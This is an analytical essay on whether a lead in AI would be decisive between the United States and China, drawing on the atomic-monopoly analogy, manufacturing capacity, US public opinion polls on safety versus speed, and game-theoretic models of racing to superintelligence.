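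Part of the reason is that the United States had few bombs, about 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and crews needed days to assemble one. Those bombs could have killed an enormous number of people, but they could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe or enabled the United States to govern the Soviet Union afterwards. Some Americans urged an attack before the Soviets had their own bomb, but Truman's government never attempted one.

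Secrecy did not preserve the lead either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviets details of the bomb's design, and their first bomb closely copied the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. Historians generally think spying saved them a year or two. The Soviets had capable physicists and a government willing to spend whatever was necessary, so they would have built a bomb without it.

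The comparison with the American atomic monopoly supports doubts that an AI lead would be decisive. Four years as the only country with the atomic bomb did not give the United States control over its main rival, so three months with a better AI system probably wouldn't either. But the American lead did not grow on its own, because bombs could not design better bombs. An AI system that did its own research might keep extending its lead, and developers could copy it onto as many chips as they had. The monopoly is therefore strong evidence that a lead is hard to turn into control over rivals, but weaker evidence about how long an AI lead would last.

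### Theft, copying and sabotage

A follower can catch up by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework with five levels of security, the highest of which can withstand a top-priority operation by a capable state. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level five would take much longer than a few months. According to Globaia, the AI Futures Project thinks China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher and follow within a few months.

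A stolen model would help China less than it helps the leader, though. China has about a seventh of America's computing power, so it could run roughly a seventh as many copies. The model would also soon be outdated. If progress were four times faster than the index's recent trend, the stolen model would be 14 points behind the newest one on the index three months after the theft. China could steal the next model, but American companies would presumably guard it better. Stealing the training method would be more valuable, because China could use it to keep improving the model.

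Followers can also learn from published research and distill the leader's models. This works best when each advance takes the leader more resources than the last. Leaders can respond by publishing less and keeping their best models to themselves. Some of this is already happening. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But Christiano pointed out that secrecy also reduces the leader's revenue.

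If copying fails, a rival can attack the leader's large data centers. These are expensive and impossible to hide, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage or a missile strike could stop work there almost immediately. As Katzke and Futerman argued, the temptation to attack grows with the leader's expected advantage, so a more valuable lead is also more dangerous to hold. Better AI might help the leader protect its computers and buildings, but nobody knows whether it will help defenders more than attackers.

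### Factories and electricity

Designs have to be built before they affect a war or an economy. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kahl called this "turning bits into atoms" and said China was most likely to "completely eat our lunch" there. Klaassen and McDonald put China's manufacturing workforce at about 105 million, compared with 13 million in the United States. China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. In 2024 it generated more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, which they say exceeds the total for the United States, the European Union and India.

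Greater manufacturing capacity can quickly cancel a short lead. Suppose an American AI system designs a much better drone three months before a Chinese one does. American factories make 10,000 a month, so the United States has 30,000 when China starts production. If Chinese factories make 100,000 a month, China catches up in ten days. With a three-year lead, the United States would have 360,000 drones when China started, and China would need four months to catch up. The United States would also have had three years to use them.

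Far more capable AI might solve the manufacturing problem by designing factories that machines can build quickly, or by making existing American factories much more productive. People who expect an industrial explosion think robots will eventually make robots with little human labor. But people will have to build the first generation of those robots, and China currently has more of the workers, suppliers and electricity needed. If Davidson is right that a larger industrial economy could outgrow the rest, China may be better placed than the United States as long as its AI is only slightly worse.

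Dan Wang draws a similar conclusion in the letter quoted by the Lowy Institute. He thinks the United States should build more power plants, revive its manufacturing and help companies and workers use AI. Otherwise, he writes, China might do better "when compute is no longer the main bottleneck". Compute is still a bottleneck for now, and America's advantage in chips is at least as large as China's advantage in factories. The outcome may depend on whether America catches up in manufacturing before China catches up in chips.

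History also suggests that inventing a technology matters less than using it widely. Klaassen and McDonald cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that countries usually gain more from spreading a technology through the economy than from small improvements in its performance. Klaassen and McDonald estimate that only 40% of firms in the United States and Europe have made AI part of their work. A model three months behind the best is good enough for most factories and hospitals, so the country with the best models could still fall behind economically.

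This argument is strongest when the best models are only a little better than the rest. Few people would use an assistant from three months ago if the new one could run a factory. Past general-purpose technologies such as electricity didn't improve their own designs. If AI starts doing that quickly, Ding's historical cases will be a poorer guide.

### Kahl's case for two winners

Kahl expects neither the United States nor China to win outright. He writes in *Foreign Affairs* that the most plausible result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in different parts of AI. American companies would keep the best models and the most computing power. Chinese companies would spread slightly worse but cheaper models around the world and put AI into more machines and factories. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre had already divided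 the contest into five races, including inventing AI and adopting it in the economy and in national security organizations.

Much of the evidence fits a divided outcome. The lead in models is narrow, at three months, and the gaps in chips and factories are large but favor opposite sides. Kahl thinks that letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China makes a divided outcome more likely, because it would help Chinese companies offer good enough AI elsewhere. He wants the United States to prepare for a long competition while working with China on the risks they share.

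The main weakness in Kahl's argument is his claim that a lead in one part of AI does not automatically produce a lead in the others. That has been true so far. But if AI could do nearly all research and design, the country with the best AI could use it to improve its chips, factories and weapons at the same time, and the separate races would begin to merge. Kahl published the article in January 2026, ten months before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled. The estimate makes his forecast somewhat less likely, though not improbable, since people were still directing the research and Chinese models were still close behind.

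The United States and China would also both have to remain major powers. A small American advantage that compounds every year could eventually make China a minor power, even if China kept its deterrent and its factories. But that would happen only if China stopped learning from the United States, and it has shown no sign of stopping.

### Is racing worth it?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country should not race to AGI even if it cares only about itself. They begin with the usual case for racing, which is based on a prisoner's dilemma. If neither of two countries races, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

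They lower the score for racing together from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because being first may not bring domination. They say only the order of the scores matters, not the exact numbers.

| The rival's choice | Your score if you hold back | Your score if you race |
|---|---|---|
| The rival holds back | 3 | 3 |
| The rival races | 0 | 1 |

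They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking that is correct, because racing and holding back score the same when the rival holds back. But racing still scores higher when the rival races, so a country that could not influence its rival, and was even slightly worried that the rival would race, would do better to race. The revised table alone does not support the claim that racing is against a country's interests.

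Their argument works if holding back makes the rival less likely to race, and they believe it does. Suppose China would race with 90% probability if America raced, but only 50% if America held back. Racing then gives America an average score of 1.2, and holding back gives 1.5. With these scores, holding back is better whenever it reduces the probability that China races by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. The evidence that China is not yet racing for AGI makes such a reduction plausible, but nobody has measured it.

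Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also want governments to change the scores through an agreement that both sides can verify, with penalties for breaking it, which would make racing alone less attractive. They also consider deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. But they worry that it could lead to war and would work only until better algorithms let developers do without the huge data centers that are easiest to attack.

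A more pessimistic view of AI changes the table in their favor. If a race between both countries would probably end in human extinction, it should score lower than losing to a rival. A country should then hold back even if it is certain that the other will race. The paper mentions this possibility in a footnote and sets it aside. The score for a race between both countries may be the most important number in the table, because two people who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether to race if one thinks a foreign victory is the worst possible outcome and the other thinks extinction is worse.

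## What does the public believe, and does fear of China change its view of slowing down?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most also want the United States to lead in it, though many think China is already ahead. When pollsters make people choose between safety and US leadership, they usually find a majority for safety, but some find an even split. The result depends largely on whether pollsters tell people that caution could let China get ahead.

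### Who do Americans think is ahead?

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 36% of 3,488 adults thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Pew rotated the order of the first two answers, so China's place on the list doesn't explain the gap.

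The 36% who put China first were mistaken if they had AI models in mind, because China's best models were still about three months behind in December. They would have a better case if they were thinking of robots or factories, but Pew asked only about developing AI. Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the impression, since the share who put China first is 36% among both users and non-users.

The impression also predates ChatGPT. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI. Some respondents compared American AI research with that of other industrialized countries, and others did the same for Chinese research. About 46% of the first group rated American research above average or the best in the world, while 52% of the second group gave Chinese research one of those ratings. Zhang and Dafoe noted that the two countries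 led the world by almost any measure, so the public was underrating both.

Americans are more pessimistic than optimistic about how AI will affect competition with China, but it's hard to say exactly what they fear. In a February and March survey of 1,330 adults, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 43% expected AI to have a negative effect on "U.S. competition with China" over the next ten years, and 5% expected a positive one. People could have answered "negative" because they thought America would lose or because they thought the rivalry would become more dangerous, and those two groups might want opposite policies.

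### How much do they want to lead?

Pew Research Center (2026) also asked how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. It found that 43% called this extremely (22%) or very (21%) important, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports more enthusiasm for American leadership in AI. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of that leadership from 0 to 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6, including 37% who gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public's answer to whether AI is a must-win contest was "a resounding yes".

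Much of the difference between 43% and 72% comes from the different answer scales. Pew labeled each of its five answers, and its 43% leaves out everyone who chose "somewhat important". RAND defined only the ends of its scale, with 0 as unimportant and 10 as critical to the national interest. Someone who thinks leadership is somewhat important might pick a 6 or a 7, which RAND includes in its 72%. Including the "somewhat important" answers raises Pew's total to 77%, and counting only 9s and 10s lowers RAND's to 44%.

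The two surveys' answers can't be converted exactly. RAND's respondents look keener at the top of the scale, where 37% chose the highest score, compared with 22% in Pew's survey. But RAND asked about leadership in using AI as well as developing it, and asked more than a year earlier.

RAND also found that people who said they knew more about AI considered American leadership more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from people's general attitude toward China. If that is right, teaching people about AI would do little to change the worry.

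Neither survey shows where leadership ranks among other goals. The AP-NORC Center asked about several goals in a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults. According to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but slightly under half said so about competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so nobody had to choose between them. Even so, beating China is clearly not most people's first priority for AI policy.

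### Polls that make people choose

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for "a more cautious path" in AI, surveyed 1,040 voters in June 2024 and gave the results to TIME. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll, for which a Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly interviewed 1,001 registered voters. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and its head of product describes the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026).

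Politico has published two relevant polls. Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, separates Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement from those who don't. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) summarizes the other, from September, just after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown.

| Poll | Cautious choice | Fast choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
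| AI Policy Institute, 2024, first question (TIME) | "taking a careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024, second question (TIME) | Use the American lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50% for caution, 23% for speed |
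| Fox News, 2025 (Balara) | Develop AI carefully to manage potential risks to the United States | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 for caution, 2 in 10 for speed |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead to China | Less strict rules | A majority for stricter rules, and more Republicans for them than against |
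| Politico, May 2026, Trump voters only | Make sure AI is safe and well regulated, even if China develops faster | Develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | 54% of non-MAGA Trump voters for caution; MAGA voters tied at 42% each |
| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | Accept slowing down and possibly falling behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Reject slowing down on those terms | Split |

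Change Research had asked 2,299 registered voters a similar question in March 2025, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if those made American companies less competitive globally. Most of them also wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's AI. As Swartz puts it, voters care about both safety and competitiveness, and most choose safety when they can have only one.

### Why some polls find a majority and others a tie

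The Fox News question mentions a benefit of caution, managing risks, but no downside. A voter can choose caution while believing that America would stay ahead anyway. Change Research and Politico tell people that they might have to accept Chinese gains. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 45 want caution even if America falls behind, 35 want it only if America keeps its lead, and 20 want speed. The same voters would favor caution 80–20 if the question left out the downside, but speed 55–45 if it said America would fall behind.

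Pollsters also ask about different kinds of caution. Change Research asked about stricter rules, and many rules, such as a requirement to test a model before release, need not delay American developers by much. The September Politico question was about slowing down, which directly gives up at least part of the lead. A voter could sensibly support the rules and oppose the slowdown. The AI Policy Institute's first question was about an even milder kind of caution, keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which people worried about China would also want.

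The institute's second question offered respondents the option of using the American lead to stop every country from building powerful AI. Respondents who feared China could therefore choose safety without choosing to fall behind. The option assumed that the United States could stop China, which many advocates of racing doubt. The cautious side led 50% to 23%, but 27% chose neither, so it would be wrong to say that two-thirds of the public took the cautious side.

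Politico's tie in May was among MAGA Trump voters, who are probably among the Americans least likely to support regulation, so a national majority could still favor safety. The September split is more surprising because it covers all respondents. In the same poll, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, so some of them must be unwilling to risk the US lead, or at least unsure. They may think the possibility is small, or that Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad.

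Advocacy groups paid for several of the polls that favor caution. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, commissioned a poll that Jones (2026) describes in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. Respondents to the poll supported guardrails and copyright protection more than they supported leading China in technology.

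These sponsors had an interest in the answer and could choose the wording. But Fox News had no obvious interest in the result and still found one of the largest majorities for caution, so sponsorship can't be the main explanation. The wording of the two choices probably matters more.

### What people say when nobody mentions China

In September 2026, other pollsters asked about the pace of AI development without mentioning the risk of losing to China. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

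The Quinnipiac University Poll found 77% in favor of stopping or slowing AI development in the same month that Politico found opinion split. Mentioning the chance of falling behind probably explains some of the difference, but it may not explain all of it, because the two pollsters used different questions and samples. Politico also asked whether slowing down was acceptable, while Quinnipiac let people choose among several speeds, and many people prefer a moderate option when they have one.

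CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, drew much the same conclusion from the Politico poll in May. "They don't actually want to shut the whole thing down," he told Politico.

Worry about the pace of AI development may have grown during the year. In April, 44% of respondents said AI was developing too quickly, according to Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). By late September, 64% in the AP-NORC survey thought so, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The two pollsters may have offered respondents different answer choices, so the true increase could be much smaller than 20 points.

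### Republicans and Democrats

The parties' views were closer two years ago. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll, equal shares of Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach. In the September 2026 AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The questions differ too much to measure the change, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap.

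Trump may be part of the reason. He has opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and voters often adopt the positions of politicians they like. The May Politico poll fits this explanation, since MAGA Trump voters were 12 points less likely than his other voters to put safety first, but they may instead have been more hostile to China to begin with. Trust in the president also affects whether people think the administration has done enough to make sure the United States leads in AI. In the poll, 55% of MAGA voters said it had, compared with 43% of other Trump voters and 26% of Kamala Harris voters.

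Republican politicians who argue against regulation because of China are still much more opposed to it than their own voters. Only 13% of Trump voters told Politico that the government should stay out of regulating AI, and about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in summer 2026 that 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 9% thought it had done too much.

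### Asking the same people twice

Asking the same people before and after they consider China removes some of the differences between polls. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, first asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States or policies that allow it. They preferred limits by 66% to 19%. After the group had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, they still preferred limits, but by 50% to 33%, so the margin shrank from 47 points to 17.

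On these figures, fear of China considerably reduces support for caution but doesn't produce a majority for speed. But the shift may overstate the effect. People who have just answered questions about a Chinese threat can easily guess why the interviewer is asking again, and some will change their answers to fit. Others change their answers whenever they are asked the same question twice. A second group that answered twice without hearing about China would have shown how often that happens.

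The wording was also strong. Respondents considered the possibility that the Chinese Communist Party would become the world leader, rather than that the American lead would narrow. In a real debate, they would presumably also hear from people who think the threat is exaggerated.

### Zhang and Dafoe's experiment

Random assignment solves these problems. If a researcher randomly assigns people different messages to read, the groups should otherwise be alike, so any large difference in their later answers must come from the message. Zhang and Dafoe included such an experiment in their 2018 survey and describe it in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

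Every respondent first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China, with billions of dollars going into uses such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. One group read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three short news articles:

- **Stay ahead:** the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a senior National Security Council official.
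- **Risks of an arms race:** the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity:** the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two policies. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that means giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could mean joint research between laboratories or common safety standards.

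On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment in AI and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so a person's view on military investment barely predicted their view on cooperation. Among those who favored cooperation, 29% also favored more military AI. They may be confused, but this could also be a considered view, since a person can want both a stronger army and a treaty with their country's main rival, as many people did during the Cold War.

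Only Musk's warning had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and people who read it were more likely to see the two policies as incompatible. The message about staying ahead did little to change preferences.

Race language may still have an effect that the experiment did not measure. Every respondent, including those who read no article, had already read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured only what a further argument about the race adds. Many people may also have wanted to stay ahead of China before they took the survey, which would leave the first article little room to persuade them.

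The success of Musk's warning is also hard to interpret. Hawking's article warned of the same catastrophic war but barely moved opinion. Readers may have trusted Musk more, or its appeal to common humanity may have made Hawking's warning seem less urgent. The difference could also be due to chance, because testing three messages on two policies makes six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance about a quarter of the time. Zhang and Dafoe described their survey's findings as "more suggestive than conclusive".

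The experiment is more than eight years old. In 2018 few Americans had used a chatbot, and Musk was much less of a partisan figure. Few experiments have compared describing AI development as a race with leaving the race out, even though politicians and companies have spent years and a great deal of money on race language.

### Would Americans support a treaty?

The public likes the idea of an agreement with China but doesn't expect China to keep one. In a November 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 59% supported an agreement between the United States and China to ban AI in drone warfare, and 20% did not, according to Corvino and Li's *Survey* (2024). A month earlier, 71% disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. Support for cooperation and support for competition were both common, as in Zhang and Dafoe's survey.

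America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% trusted it a great deal. But the question was about trust and didn't mention inspections. Governments put inspections into arms control treaties because they don't trust each other, so a voter who distrusts Beijing might well support a treaty that includes them.

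Zhang and Dafoe asked people how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on particular problems. The average answer was 48% for making sure AI systems share human values and 40% for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy. These estimates are fairly hopeful, but they predate the 2022 chip controls and several years of worsening relations.

### China and Europe

There is little comparable evidence from China. The best is an April 2024 survey by Nick Corvino and Boshen Li of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in the country. Of these students, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. In 2023, between 58% and 61% of Americans polled by YouGov supported a pause, depending on the wording of the question.

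Fear of falling behind America probably doesn't explain the students' answers, because a worldwide pause would have stopped American companies too. The students were simply more optimistic about AI. About 80% thought it would do more good than harm, and only 17% thought it could threaten the human race. Yet 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that it would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

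In a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group, only 27% of Chinese respondents supported a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, but 91% wanted a compulsory framework for the ethics, safety and governance of large models used in social services. Chinese respondents seem to distinguish between regulating AI and slowing it down even more sharply than Americans do.

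Corvino and Li warn against applying their results to the whole country. Their respondents were elite students in Beijing who had to supply their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment. This could discourage them from criticizing the government, and their answers on regulation and cooperation match official policy. Their views may still matter more than those of a random sample, since some of them will run China's AI companies and ministries.

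There is even less evidence from Europe. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026), a Politico article about an international survey by the polling firm Public First, reports that people see the United States as falling behind China. So people abroad share the American impression, though they have much less at stake in the rivalry. The result doesn't show whether Europeans would accept slower AI development in Europe, which hardly has a lead to lose.

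### Do people believe in a permanent winner?

None of these pollsters asked whether the first country to build far more capable AI would stay ahead for good. People can call leadership very important because they want jobs, a stronger army or national prestige, and they could want all of these even if no country's lead were permanent. The AI Policy Institute came closest when it offered a "decisive advantage" over Beijing as the reward for racing, and 23% chose that option. But those who rejected it may have doubted the advantage, thought the race too dangerous, or preferred the alternative.

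Pew found that about 51% of Americans expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% expect it to narrow the gap. People can expect a wider gap without expecting a winner-take-all outcome, because dozens of rich countries could come out ahead and poorer ones could still catch up later.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. A pollster could ask whether a country that fell a year behind in AI could ever catch up, then check whether people who answered no were less willing to slow down. To find out whether the belief causes the unwillingness, the pollster could randomly assign half the sample to read an argument that such a lead would be permanent and the other half to read an unrelated article.

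In Pew's figures, the groups that more often say China is ahead are less concerned about America leading. Among Democrats, 43% say China is more advanced and 34% call American leadership extremely or very important. Among Republicans, the figures are 30% and 54%. Women are also more likely than men to say China is ahead (41% to 31%) and less likely to call American leadership important (36% to 50%). This hints that the belief that the leader wins forever is not common, because people who held it and thought China was already ahead should be the most anxious for America to lead. Individuals within each group may not follow the same pattern, which Pew could check with the answers it already has.

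## How could the belief itself make AI development less safe?

A developer who thinks second place is worthless has a reason to skip safety work. The belief that AI is winner-take-all could therefore do harm even if it is false and few people hold it, as long as it influences the people who decide how carefully to build the most capable models. Most of the evidence for this comes from game theory and role-playing exercises, because outsiders rarely see how real developers make these decisions.

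### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can each go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

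A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, but if e is 1, it sees a rival's safe AI as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, all n teams choose the same level of safety. To find that level, imagine that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

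- **Gain:** The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth the difference, se. The total gain is εse/μ.
- **Loss:** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain from cutting more equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = μ/(ne). If the formula gives more than 1, they take every precaution.

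With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 0.5, safety is 1 and there is no risk of disaster. If e rises to 1, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50%. The technology is the same in both cases, and only the teams' view of losing has changed. With five teams and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. A larger μ makes the race safer, because a team gains little by skimping on precautions when skill mostly decides who wins.

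More information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Whose capability each team knows | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Teams take more risks when they know they are weak and need to make up for it, or when they know a rival is close behind and could overtake them if they were careful. AI companies today are probably closest to the bottom row, since they can test one another's products as soon as they come out, though not the models they keep private.

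Developers may still have reason to share their progress. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, but real governments can, and they would need to inspect each other's work before they trusted a treaty. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. They also assume that every precaution slows a team down, which isn't always true, because customers will pay for an AI system that reliably follows instructions. But a company that delays a release for a month of testing does face the model's tradeoff between safety and speed.

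### Why expecting a single winner raises enmity

Enmity (e) in this model is the difference in value between winning and losing, divided by the difference between winning and disaster, so it need not involve hatred. Suppose a government scores a win at 100 and a disaster at 0. If it expects the loser to stay independent and catch up within a few years, it might score a rival's win at 50, which makes e 0.5. If it instead expects the winner to rule forever, it might score a rival's win at 0, which makes e 1. In the example with two uninformed teams, that change alone raises the chance of disaster from zero to one half.

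In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, writing with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that officials who apply the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to AI might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Taken literally, the slogan means that defeat is worse than death, which puts the enmity level e above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

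Fear of disaster has the opposite effect. Suppose the government still scores a rival's win at 0 but thinks losing control of AI would mean extinction, which it scores at −900. Losing the race is now 100 points worse than winning and a disaster is 1,000 points worse, so e is only 0.1. A government can therefore believe that AI is winner-take-all and still be careful. The belief is most dangerous in people who fear a rival's victory about as much as they fear losing control.

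### When self-interest favors a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model both fears in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two countries each choose either to race toward superintelligence or to pause to make it safe. If a racing country wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means winner-take-all. If either country loses control, both get −C. In the earlier model's terms, enmity e equals W/(1 + C), so it rises with the winner's advantage and falls as the disaster gets worse.

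Suppose the countries are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning eventually. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, but it also takes on the risk of disaster. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| What happens | If W = 1 | If W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 0.8 |
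| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 |
| Each pauses whatever the other does | C above 8.9 | C above 5.9 |

Even a government that believes AI is winner-take-all could rationally keep to a mutual pause, as long as it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Many people who worry about extinction would put that ratio far higher. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also makes a pause easier to sustain. Doubling that uncertainty in the model lowers the threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8, because neither country can count on a sprint succeeding.

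The result depends on the assumed dangers of racing. If a country that won by racing had a 5% chance of losing control of its superintelligence instead of 15%, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. The assumptions also favor pausing. In the model, a country that pauses always keeps control of any superintelligence it builds, and it still has an 18% chance of beating a rival that races. In reality, a pause might end before anyone had learned to control superintelligence.

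Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the government AI safety institutes founded since 2023. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, but Trump revoked it, so the trend in Washington is less clear than they suggest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their affiliation is a reason to check the paper's assumptions, though its algebra is sound.

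### The stag hunt

Game theorists call it a stag hunt when the outcome depends on trust. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help and the rabbit otherwise, so cooperation is stable once they trust each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough, because each player does better by defecting even when the other is certain to cooperate.

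*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt because winning it would be dangerous. In its example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so the country should hold back if *p* is more than 1/9.

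This is very little trust, but the numbers are only an illustration. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the country would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects the winner to get everything will give racing alone a high value.

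*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The post assumes that if both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence. A country whose rival has paused must therefore choose between no superintelligence and building it alone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make superintelligence not worth building. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect this choice, because a rival that has paused cannot win.

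However, the more a country fears losing, the more it needs to trust its rival before it agrees to pause. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9, and whoever builds superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing doom. If a rival's safe victory would be no worse than the present, a country should pause as long as it thinks its rival is at least 29% likely to pause too. If a rival's victory would be as bad as doom, that likelihood must be at least 80%. So the winner-take-all belief can prevent an agreement that both countries would prefer to a race.

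Fear of losing raises the threshold for a stable pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, where one of the paused countries can still win. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, however, a pause means that nobody wins. A government that fears losing might therefore accept a ban on superintelligence more readily than rules that only slow everyone down, if it could check that its rival was obeying.

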